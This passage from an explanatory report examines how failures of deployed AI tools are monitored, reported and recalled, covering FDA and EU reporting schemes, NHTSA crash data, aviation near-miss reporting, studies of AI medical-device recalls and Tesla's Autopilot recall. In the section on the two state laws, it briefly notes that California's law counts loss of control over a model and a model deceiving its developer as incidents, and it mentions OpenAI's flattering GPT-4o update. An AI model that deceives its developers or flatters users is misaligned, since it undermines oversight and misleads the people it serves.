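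The association also suggested government grants, training and technical help for rural hospitals and others that lack the staff for monitoring. It says many of these hospitals have not adopted any AI tools, so a heavy monitoring duty could widen the gap between them and richer hospitals.

Even without a statistician, a small hospital that does buy the X-ray tool can ask the maker, before signing, for current results from hospitals with the same type of detector, and make regular updates a condition of the contract. Schabacker advises buyers to find out who else uses a device and whether those places are comparable. A similar hospital that already monitors the tool may be the best available source of evidence.

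After installation, the hospital can keep a list of every confirmed collapse and check whether the tool flagged it. With 50 collapses a year, this takes about one check a week. The hospital will not be able to detect a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of collapses flagged, but it could detect a drop to 80% within a year. The list is much more useful if the hospital shares it with others. The hospital can also tell the maker whenever it changes its X-ray equipment, and have radiologists read every film with extra care until the maker has shown that the tool works with the changed equipment.

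## How incidents are reported and why many are not

A small hospital that keeps a list of confirmed collapsed lungs will occasionally find one that the X-ray tool missed. The provider, the regulator and other hospitals using the tool need to know about the miss, and an incident report is the usual way to tell them. Unlike monitoring, which checks a sample of cases chosen in advance, incident reporting depends on someone noticing an error and taking the trouble to report it.

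### From an error to a report

A report is the last step in a chain. The tool makes a harmful error, somebody notices it, somebody connects it with the tool, and somebody files a report. The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

| | Harmful errors | Noticed | Linked to the AI | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 90 (30%) | 9 (10%) |
| Users notice half as many errors | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 45 (30%) | 4 or 5 (10%) |
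| Errors double and users notice one in ten | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 6 (10%) |
| Staff learn to look for errors and report them | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 180 (30%) | 54 (30%) |

If users check less and notice half as many errors, reports fall from nine to four or five, although the tool is no safer. In the third row, the tool makes twice as many errors, but users check so much less that reports still fall by a third. Complacency is therefore hard to detect from incident reports, because the errors users miss go unreported. A regulator may mistake the falling count for good news and say so, which would give users a reason to check even less.

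It is just as easy to mistake a high number of reports for a sign of a more dangerous tool. The hospitals in the last row file six times as many reports as those in the first because they are more careful, even though their tool makes the same number of errors.

At the starting rates, fewer than one harmful error in a hundred leads to a report. The imaginary hospital's tool missed 20 collapses a year before the new X-ray detector arrived and 80 a year afterwards. Even if every miss did harm, the hospital would go from filing one report every five or six years to one about every 17 months, which is too few for anyone to spot the faulty combination of tool and detector.

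An AI tool's part in an error is easy to miss even when the error is obvious. Suppose a patient returns to the emergency department with a collapsed lung, and a second look at an X-ray from two days earlier shows that it was already visible. The doctor will probably blame the radiologist who signed the report. Because the AI tool that checked the X-ray raised no flag, the patient's notes may not mention the tool.

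A doctor who does suspect the tool may still think there is nothing to report. FDA rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The provider claimed that the tool would catch 95% of collapses, so a single miss is within specification. Twenty misses in 100 would fall outside it, but twenty different doctors may each have seen only one.

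### What the main schemes require

| Scheme | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports (MAUDE database) | Makers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths and serious injuries; for makers, also malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred | Makers: 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is necessary. Hospitals: 10 working days | Most of each report, without patients' names |
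| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The article does not require publication |
| US Standing General Order on crashes | Carmakers, suppliers and operators that the regulator names | Crashes above a set severity with the automation in use up to 30 seconds before | 5 days for serious crashes; the 15th of the next month for lesser ones | Most fields; makers can ask to withhold three |
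| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest AI models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar incidents | 72 hours | Probably summaries only |

MAUDE stands for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Hospitals, doctors and patients may also report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they don't have to. The maker must report dangerous malfunctions, but it can report only those it hears about. If a radiologist catches a collapsed lung that the X-ray tool missed, the hospital doesn't legally have to report the miss.

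The AI Act defines a serious incident broadly, as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms, as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025). "Indirectly" should cover a radiologist who misses a collapse because the tool raised no flag. But under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 73 requires makers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A missed collapse falls under the EU's medical device law, which has its own duty to report serious incidents. If the tool missed more collapses in women than in men, the AI Act's reporting duty might apply as well. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a similar division in finance, where only incidents such as discriminatory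 loan decisions need an additional report under the Act.

The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2025 but published only a draft, with a reporting template, that September. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the reporting duty now seems to be on hold along with the high-risk rules.

The American crash order is already producing reports. It covers fully automated cars and partial automation ("Level 2"), where the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in force since 16 June 2025, requires a company to report a Level 2 crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies must act on allegations and news stories even before verifying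 them. A late or incomplete report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day.

Under this design, a carmaker does not have to decide whether its software caused the crash, because it is enough that the software was running shortly beforehand. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the agency wanted a broad, objective definition that left companies few subjective judgements to make. Under Article 73, by contrast, the provider reports once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. A medical regulator could copy the American approach by requiring a report whenever a doctor diagnoses a collapsed lung within seven days of an X-ray that the tool did not flag. Some of those lungs would have collapsed after the X-ray, but an investigator could identify those cases later by looking at the image.

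The two state laws deal with much rarer events. Under California's law, incidents include deaths or injuries from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) or from loss of control over a model. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified, and neither would a new language model that made the X-ray tool's draft reports less accurate, even in 100 hospitals at once.

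### What the reports have shown so far

Most AI devices have no incident reports. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE in November 2024 for reports on 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. They found reports for 36 devices (5.2%). The 489 reported events were 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

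The other 655 devices may be safe, but it may also be that few hospitals use them or that their errors go unnoticed. The 489 events may not all be AI errors, because the FDA's list includes entire scanners, which can break down for reasons unrelated to AI. Lin and colleagues found reports for 2.0% of the devices authorised since 2021 and 7.1% of the older ones, but the newer devices had had less time to go wrong. Researchers who study recalls also use MAUDE, so these gaps affect their work too.

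A survey by ECRI suggests that many errors are hard to recognise, even for the people a hospital would expect to know about them. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. About 31% had, 34% had not and 35% were unsure.

In the same survey, 9% of respondents (about 11 people) said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. This figure counts respondents who knew of an error, not the errors themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often patients are harmed. The AI tools respondents encountered most were "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The FDA generally does not treat these as medical devices, so if a scribe writes down the wrong dose, the error may not fall under any mandatory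 reporting scheme.

ECRI published the survey when it expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI explicitly, as Pennic (2026) reported in August in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*. The network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. It now also accepts reports of wrong AI outputs that someone caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is voluntary, so it helps only after someone has noticed an error and suspected the AI.

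### Why counts cannot give rates

In July 2026 Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in 236 reported crashes, four of them fatal. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, notes that this was the highest monthly total so far. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year from all companies, or roughly 309 a month, so Tesla's July total was about three-quarters of the expected monthly average for the whole industry.

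Tesla's higher crash count could mean that its software is unusually dangerous, or that its drivers use it much more. Suppose one carmaker reports 200 crashes over 400 million miles of assisted driving, and another reports 50 over 50 million. The first reports four times as many crashes but half as many per mile. Suppose also that the first learns of all its crashes, while the second learns of only half, for instance because its cars don't transmit data and it relies on customer complaints. The second carmaker's true crash rate would then be four times the first's.

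NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order. In May 2026, it responded to requests for mileage data by saying that the order is an early-warning system, not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for finding defects, because one report of a car stopping on a motorway for no reason can justify an investigation. But without mileage, nobody outside the companies can tell from the reports whether a record monthly count reflects more danger or more driving. Even with mileage, a fair comparison would need to account for the type of road, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

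Changes to the reporting rules also affect the number of reported crashes. Before June 2025, carmakers had to report a Level 2 crash if a tow truck removed the car. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised NHTSA for dropping this requirement where nobody needed hospital treatment and none of the other criteria applied. A drop in reports after that date could come from the rule change alone. Some older figures are also inaccurate because companies classified driver-assistance systems as full automation or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records.

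The 2025 version also ended the duty to send a monthly report when there had been no crashes. This saves paperwork, but a missing report can now mean either that there were no crashes or that nobody checked for them. FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, avoids this ambiguity by requiring providers to report when they have had no incidents.

MAUDE has the same gap as the crash data, because a report about an X-ray tool does not include the number of films the tool has processed. The provider of the imaginary tool logs that number. If it published monthly totals for each version, a regulator could calculate reports per million films. This rate would still be far below the true error rate, but a sudden change in it would be easier to interpret.

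### The dispute over redacted crash reports

NHTSA publishes crash reports every month, but it lets companies claim that three fields contain confidential business information. These are the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. When all three are blacked out, readers can tell that a car crashed with the software running, but not which version was running or what the software did.

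In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes where a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. That month, Lambert (2026) began keeping a public list of such cases in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that an investigation had identified three more deaths in the federal records.

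None of these records proves that the software caused a crash, because the order covers any crash within 30 seconds of the software's use. The driver may have taken over and then made a mistake. Companies can hide the written account, which is the field most likely to help a reader tell whether the software was the cause.

NHTSA sees the full reports, so the redactions do not stop it from investigating. It says that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, that companies should keep their confidentiality claims narrow, and that it will keep reviewing whether it can publish more. Meanwhile, drivers and outside researchers cannot see the redacted details. If one version of a driving system sometimes stops in a live lane, its drivers would want to know before the agency finishes an investigation, which can take years.

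### What aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, under which pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and close calls in confidence. NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Its analysts can phone the reporter with questions before removing the details that would identify anyone. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the agency will usually also waive the penalty. The protection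 does not cover crimes or accidents.

Such protection makes people more willing to report. In the illustrative chain, the number of reports would triple if people reported 30% of linked errors instead of 10%. Protection also makes people more candid. A radiologist might tell a confidential scheme, "I had stopped looking closely at unflagged films by then." That admission may be the most useful part of the report for anyone studying complacency, but no software log would record it, and few people would write it in a report that their employer could use against them.

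Near misses can also give early warning that people have stopped checking. Suppose the X-ray tool misses 80 collapses a year. While radiologists read carefully, they catch 60 of these, and the other 20 harm patients. A year later they check less carefully and catch only 20, so 60 harm patients. Near misses have fallen by two-thirds, which looks like an improvement unless the hospital also counts the harm. If the tool had improved, near misses and harm would both have fallen.

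NHTSA decided against asking carmakers to report near misses because of the extra work. That reason is somewhat convincing for cars, because hard braking is constant and usually doesn't indicate a problem. It is less so for the X-ray tool, because a radiologist who corrects the tool's miss has already done the work of finding it.

Hospitals worry that a written record of errors will help patients sue them. A 2005 American act partly addresses this by keeping most reports to certified patient safety organisations, including one run by ECRI, out of court. However, this also prevents injured patients from using the reports. Confidential schemes should therefore add to mandatory reports of serious harm, not replace them, and the protection should cover the person who reports, not the company whose product failed. Near-miss reports are no better than other reports for measuring error rates, because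 people choose whether to submit them.

### What a useful report contains

A report that says "the AI missed a collapsed lung" is hardly worth filing. An investigator needs enough detail to reproduce the error and to find out who else might be affected:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, program and settings, including any rented language model | Shows which other hospitals have the same fault |
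| Date and content of the latest updates | Helps to tell a new fault from an old one |
| Recent local changes, such as a new X-ray detector | The provider often does not know about them |
| The film, the tool's output and its score | Lets the provider run the case again |
| What the user saw and did | Distinguishes a missed check from a check that failed |
| What happened to the patient, and how the error came to light | Shows how serious it was and how long such errors stay hidden |

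The software version is the most important detail in an incident report. Suppose 100 similar hospitals use the tool, 25 with version 2.1 and 75 still with version 2.0, and they file 12 reports in a month. Without version numbers, the reports would look like unrelated misses. If nine of them concern version 2.1, hospitals with that version are filing nine times as many reports each as hospitals with version 2.0. Staff might look harder for errors after an update, which would explain part of the difference, but the provider would still have a good reason to pause the release and check.

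A busy doctor won't know which version of the tool they are using and should not have to look it up. The tool could have a "report this case" button that attaches the version, settings, film and output from its log, so the doctor only has to add a sentence or two. Reports would then be much more complete and much easier to file. The button would need to send a copy to somebody outside the provider, because otherwise the provider would control all the evidence about its own product.

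The provider also has to preserve the version involved in an incident until investigators can examine it. A provider that runs its software on its own servers can replace a faulty model overnight, and investigators could then no longer reproduce the error. Article 73 partly prevents this by barring the provider from altering the system during its own investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. The provider can comply and still fix the fault quickly if it keeps a working copy of the old version. The EU's draft template also has a section for data on the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*.

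Users need to hear what became of their reports, because a doctor who gets no answer is less likely to file another. ECRI follows up with everyone who reports a problem, and if it finds a wider risk, it sends a hazard report to manufacturers, care providers and regulators. NASA publishes anonymised reports and a monthly newsletter for pilots. Article 73 gives the national authority seven days to take appropriate measures and requires it to notify the Commission, but it does not require anyone to answer the hospital that noticed the error or to warn others using the same version. For the X-ray tool, a sensible minimum would be an acknowledgement within days, a warning to every hospital with the affected version as soon as the provider confirms the fault, and a short explanation once the provider knows the cause.

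### Makers' objections

Companies object to publishing details that could help competitors. A full account of a crash might explain how the software recognises obstacles, which could be a trade secret. But the car's behaviour on the road is not secret, since any witness could describe it. A company can report that its car stopped in the middle lane for 12 seconds without explaining the code that made it stop. The case for keeping software version numbers secret is even weaker, because carmakers often show them to owners on the car's screen. NHTSA could publish the version and a plain description of events in every case, and keep only the technical explanation confidential.

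Companies also worry that a report will look like an admission of fault. FDA rules say that filing one is not an admission that the device caused the harm. This protects a company's legal position better than its reputation, because a newspaper can still print the number of reports without that caveat. Publishing usage figures alongside the reports would help companies whose high counts come mainly from having many customers.

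The complaint about over-reporting is more serious. If companies must report every scratched bumper, reviewers may miss the few reports that matter. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, commented on the crash order in May. According to NHTSA, the Alliance questioned the agency's estimate of the work reporting involves and wanted five business days to report serious crashes instead of five calendar days. The agency kept its deadline, noting that companies can add information later.

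NHTSA had already greatly reduced the number of reports it requires. For fully automated cars, it no longer requires reports of damage under $1,000 unless the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. It estimates that complying with the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. That averages about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies, or roughly a month of one person's time, although companies with many crashes will spend far more. This seems like little work for reports that NHTSA says have informed numerous investigations of Level 2 systems.

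Some commenters wanted independent checks on what companies report. NHTSA refused because verification would delay the reports and add to the work. Speed matters in the first few days, but an auditor could check a random sample afterwards without delaying any reports. For a carmaker, the auditor might compare 100 police reports of serious crashes with the company's own records of when its software was running. For the X-ray tool, the auditor would take 100 confirmed misses from hospital records and count how many had been reported. That count would give a real percentage to replace the made-up ones in the chain, and a regulator could then tell whether a fall in reports meant fewer errors or less reporting.

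## What recalls of medical AI and vehicle software show

If incident reports point to a serious fault, the maker may have to recall the product, which means formally correcting it or removing it from use. A software recall may involve only an update. If the provider of the X-ray tool recalled version 2.0 because it misses collapsed lungs on films from the new detector, the hospital would probably install a corrected version and keep using the tool. Recalls leave better public records than most repairs do, so researchers use them to study which approved systems fail and how soon. The records contain much less information about whether the repairs work.

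### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised since 1995. By the end of August 2024, makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The median time from approval to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months. This probably understates how long faults take to surface, because many of the devices were new. A device authorised in August 2023, for example, was followed for only a year, so the data would miss a fault that appeared in its fourth year.

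Recall rates varied a lot between types of device:

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

A clinical performance study tests how well a device works in a clinical setting. Makers recalled devices without such a study three times as often as devices with one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But hardware could explain the difference. A scanner with built-in AI has locks, cables and moving parts that can fail, regardless of what anyone knows about its software. For example, studies might make no difference, with makers recalling 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of the rest. If 58% of the devices without a study contained hardware, and only 6% of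 those with a study did, the recall rates would still be 7.8% for devices without a study and 2.6% for those with one.

Ren and colleagues tried to separate such influences by estimating hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares how likely two kinds of device are to be recalled in a short period, such as the next month, if neither has been recalled yet and they are alike in the other respects the researchers recorded. A ratio of 2 means twice as likely, and 1 means no difference. The 95% interval contains the true ratio with 95% probability, if the model is right.

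| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware as well as software | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Safety notice in Europe, but no American incident report | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Reports with too little information | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| No information about a clinical study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

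The last of these is the most prominent in the abstract but the weakest in the table. Its interval runs from a hazard 16% lower to one three and a half times as high. Ren and colleagues counted an effect as evidence if the model gave its hazard ratio at least an 80% probability of being above 1 (or below 1, for a protective effect), which leaves up to a 20% chance that the effect goes the other way. They also considered more than 30 characteristics. If none of 30 mattered, an ordinary analysis using this rule would still pick out about 12. Their method should pick out fewer because it pulls weak effects towards zero, but only 2 of the 11 associations they report have intervals that exclude 1.

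Having no clinical study is not among those 11. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. The chance is about a third higher without a study, compared with three times as high in the raw figures.

Even the European safety notices are less informative than they look. Makers issue them to tell users about corrections, so a company that recalls a scanner in America may well issue a notice in Europe for the same fault. In that case the notice doesn't predict the recall, because both are responses to the same fault. The only clear result is therefore the one about hardware. This study is weak evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls, though they may well do so, and there are other good reasons to demand them.

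### Why three studies give different counts

Two earlier studies counted recalls of nearly the same devices: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), and the study of benefit and risk reporting by Lin and colleagues.

| | Devices | Recalls counted up to | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
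| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted separately |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | November 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | November 2024 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |

Lin and colleagues left out devices cleared after July 2023, so every device they studied had at least 15 months to fail. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall with a device, so a single fault in three products counts as three recalls. Neither choice explains why Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices and Ren and colleagues found 43. Three more months of recalls would probably add only a few devices. The rest of the gap may come from how the teams matched devices to recalls, since Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database themselves, while Ren and colleagues took the recalls from an earlier dataset. A difference of 17 devices is large when the total is about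 50, which is a good reason not to read much into whether the true recall rate is 5% or 6%.

The finding that recalls come early is better supported. Lee and colleagues estimated that makers recall 3.4% of devices within a year of clearance, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. These estimates account for newer devices having been tracked for less time, and the recall rate is still highest in the first year. Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the share reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Annual recertification would come too late to catch many of these faults.

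Lee and colleagues also found a stronger link between recalls and a lack of reported clinical validation. Devices without it had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (interval 1.6 to 4.7). The analysis adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the device contained hardware, which had the largest effect in the later study.

This evidence is little help in judging whether AI models get worse after approval. Software problems accounted for 85 of the 113 recalls that Lin and colleagues found, but most of the examples they list are ordinary programming faults, such as flipping images or bringing up another patient's scan for comparison. A single product accounted for 27 of the recalls. They give an example for each of the 40 recalled devices, and only one describes software that delayed diagnoses because it was not sensitive enough. Failures like the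 X-ray tool's may be rare, or hospitals may rarely notice them.

### When the problem is how people use the device

Among the devices that Ren and colleagues studied, makers had recalled 12 of the 31 with a reported use problem (38.7%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). Use problems cover people using the software in ways the maker did not expect, which would include the night doctors who send patients home because the X-ray tool has flagged nothing.

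According to the abstract, problems of use "most often triggered recalls". The data are less definite, because the researchers recorded whether anyone had ever reported such a problem with a device, not why the maker recalled it. Problems of use were reported for only slightly more recalled devices than faulty software (11 devices) or wrong output (10), and one device could fall into several categories. The interval for the hazard ratio for problems of use also just includes 1.

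Still, the link matters for certified systems, because products are usually tested before approval on the assumption that people will follow the instructions. If they don't, there is probably no broken part to fix, so the maker has to change the instructions, the warnings or the design and hope that people behave differently. Tesla tried this in one of the largest software recalls so far.

### The Autopilot recall

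Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents in which Teslas using the system had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. By August 2023, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the agency excluded 377 of the crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the cause was unclear. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died in these crashes. For 109 of the 211, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. Where they had data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked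 less than a second before impact.

These figures leave out attentive drivers who avoided a crash, so they don't measure how many Autopilot users were paying attention. They do show that Tesla's attention checks were too weak. The drivers who crashed had satisfied those checks, so a driver could pass them without watching the road.

Tesla filed the recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. The defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough "to prevent driver misuse". No part had broken, and Tesla estimated that all the cars had the defect.

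The remedy was an over-the-air update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) breaks down into five parts:

- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two of the models
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- a one-week ban from Autopilot after repeated inattention
- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two.

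A driver who nudged the wheel could switch off automatic steering while cruise control stayed on, and might not realise that the car had stopped steering itself. The single-pull option addresses this by making the same nudge switch off both, so the car slows noticeably.

Most of the cars received the update quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 repaired cars (89.7%) by the end of March 2024 and 2,007,492 (98.8%) by the end of 2025.

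On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry (RQ24009) into whether the remedy was adequate. The opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and five followed an accidental steering override. In preliminary tests with the camera inside the car covered, the agency could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The single-pull option, one of the five parts of the repair, was off by default in cars already on the road, so a car counted as repaired even if the option had never been active. Drivers could also switch it on or off while driving.

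Judging from those 20 crashes whether the update worked would require knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on. From August 2022 to August 2023, NHTSA had identified 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes in a little over four months is about five a month. This large drop may overstate the improvement, because the 20 came from a preliminary search, some crash reports arrive late, and many cars did not have the update for the whole period.

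In May 2024, NHTSA asked for the weekly mileage driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. This is a good test because updates spread gradually, so the cars that don't have one yet can serve as a comparison group. The test is imperfect because owners who install updates immediately may drive differently from those who delay.

Such a comparison also takes time. Suppose there are 18 crashes a month and the update prevents 30% of them. Even if every car got it on the same day and mileage stayed the same, it would take at least four months of data from before the update and four from after to distinguish the improvement from chance. Fatal crashes are far rarer, so comparing them takes longer. If a fleet has four a year and the update prevents half of them, the comparison needs about six years of data on each side.

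NHTSA seems not to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry. Other inquiries of this kind have been shorter. NHTSA's *Loss of Power Brake/Steering Assist Post Recall 22V089 Inspection* (2026) records one that ran from February 2024 to May 2026, and its *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025) records one that took less than six months. Meanwhile, Tesla has kept changing the software. By May 2024 it had adjusted the sensitivity of the new monitoring, so a conclusion about the original remedy might no longer apply to the software in the cars.

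### How many cars get the repair

Over-the-air updates are clearly better at reaching cars than workshop repairs are, at least among these four Tesla recalls:

| Recall | Repair | Cars | Repaired | By |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering bolts, 2020 | Workshop | 14,113 | 12,989 (92.0%) | End of 2025 |
| Power steering, 2022 | Update | 40,168 | 40,162 (nearly 100%) | September 2024 |
| Autopilot, 2023 | Update | 2,031,220 | 2,007,492 (98.8%) | End of 2025 |
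| Power steering, 2025 | Update | 376,241 | 375,713 (99.9%) | March 2026 |

The bolts could corrode and break, and a mechanic had to replace them. According to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 20V062* (2026), only 87.4% of those cars had been repaired by the end of 2023, almost three years after Tesla began notifying owners. The Autopilot update reached a higher share within four months. NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V818* (2025) shows that six cars in the 2022 recall still lacked the update.

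One workshop recall cannot establish a typical repair rate, and the rate for this one may be understated. The report lists no cars as scrapped or exported, although some of these cars, which were several years old when the recall began, must have left American roads by 2025. The report still counts those cars as unrepaired, even though nobody can repair them.

The completion rate for the 2025 recall is high mostly because Tesla filed the recall late. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) shows that 99.8% of the cars had been repaired by the first quarterly report. Tesla had started sending out the update in October 2023, 16 months before the filing, so nearly all the owners already had it.

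All these percentages count installations. A maker could reach 100% with an update that does nothing.

### Updates that seem to have worked

That same power steering fault is probably the best example of a successful repair. In some cars from the 2023 model year, too much voltage could damage a circuit board, causing the power steering to fail as the car came to a stop. The driver could still steer, but with much more effort. NHTSA had found 2,388 complaints and one crash by February 2024, when it intensified its investigation. The update, described in Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of EPAS Steering*, had begun reaching cars in October 2023.

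NHTSA closed the case on 25 June 2026. BASENOR's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix* (2026) reports that the agency's reasons included a fall in complaints after the update, and that it would keep monitoring the repair. BASENOR sells Tesla accessories, so it is not an ideal source, but the agency's records fit its account. By February 2024, NHTSA had received 124 complaints directly, and the closing list in its *Loss of steering control* (2026) contains 128. If the two lists cover the same kind of complaint, very few new ones arrived in more than two years.

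A second case is phantom braking, in which a car on cruise control slows sharply for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that owners' complaints grew from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022, when the agency opened an investigation. Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem that February and March. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, then closed the case, having found no collisions.

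The updates probably helped, but they may not be the only reason complaints fell. Complaints had risen and fallen with publicity, including news of another Tesla recall and of the investigation itself. Some owners will have got used to the braking or given up complaining. NHTSA said that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed.

In both cases, a fall in complaints is reasonable evidence that the repair worked, because the driver feels the fault at once, as when a steering wheel suddenly goes stiff. With the X-ray tool, a fall in complaints after a repair would mean little, because most misses go unnoticed with or without the repair. The hospital would have to test the tool again. To tell whether an update has raised the share of collapsed lungs it catches from 80% back to 95%, the hospital would need about 32 confirmed collapses, which take about a month to accumulate.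 A hundred similar hospitals would together see that many in a day. This is a small effort to find out whether a recall worked, and a regulator could reasonably require it before closing one.

Recall statistics also leave out software changes made without a recall. In the phantom braking case, Tesla changed the software in hundreds of thousands of cars without filing one. In April 2026, NHTSA closed another investigation without a recall after Tesla updated a feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. Almost all the crashes in that case had caused only minor damage. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in medicine, since they could not count software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls.

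### Robotaxis and school buses

A robotaxi company owns its cars, so it can install an update in all of them. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because they could illegally drive past a stopped school bus while its lights were flashing. It had already updated the software in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after the update. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened an inquiry.

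The cars may have passed fewer buses than before, but the continuing violations show that a fault can persist after a recall is formally complete. The district noticed the violations only because its buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, and without that independent record the recall might have looked successful.

Tesla's robotaxis now face a similar allegation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition asking the agency to investigate whether they speed near schools. The petitioner has supplied three video links, which is thin evidence. NHTSA began evaluating the claim in October and may reject the petition.

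### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does more than Autopilot, including steering on city streets, but it too needs a driver who watches the road. It relies only on cameras to monitor its surroundings, and sun glare, fog and dust can obscure their view. Separate software is supposed to detect when this happens and warn the driver.

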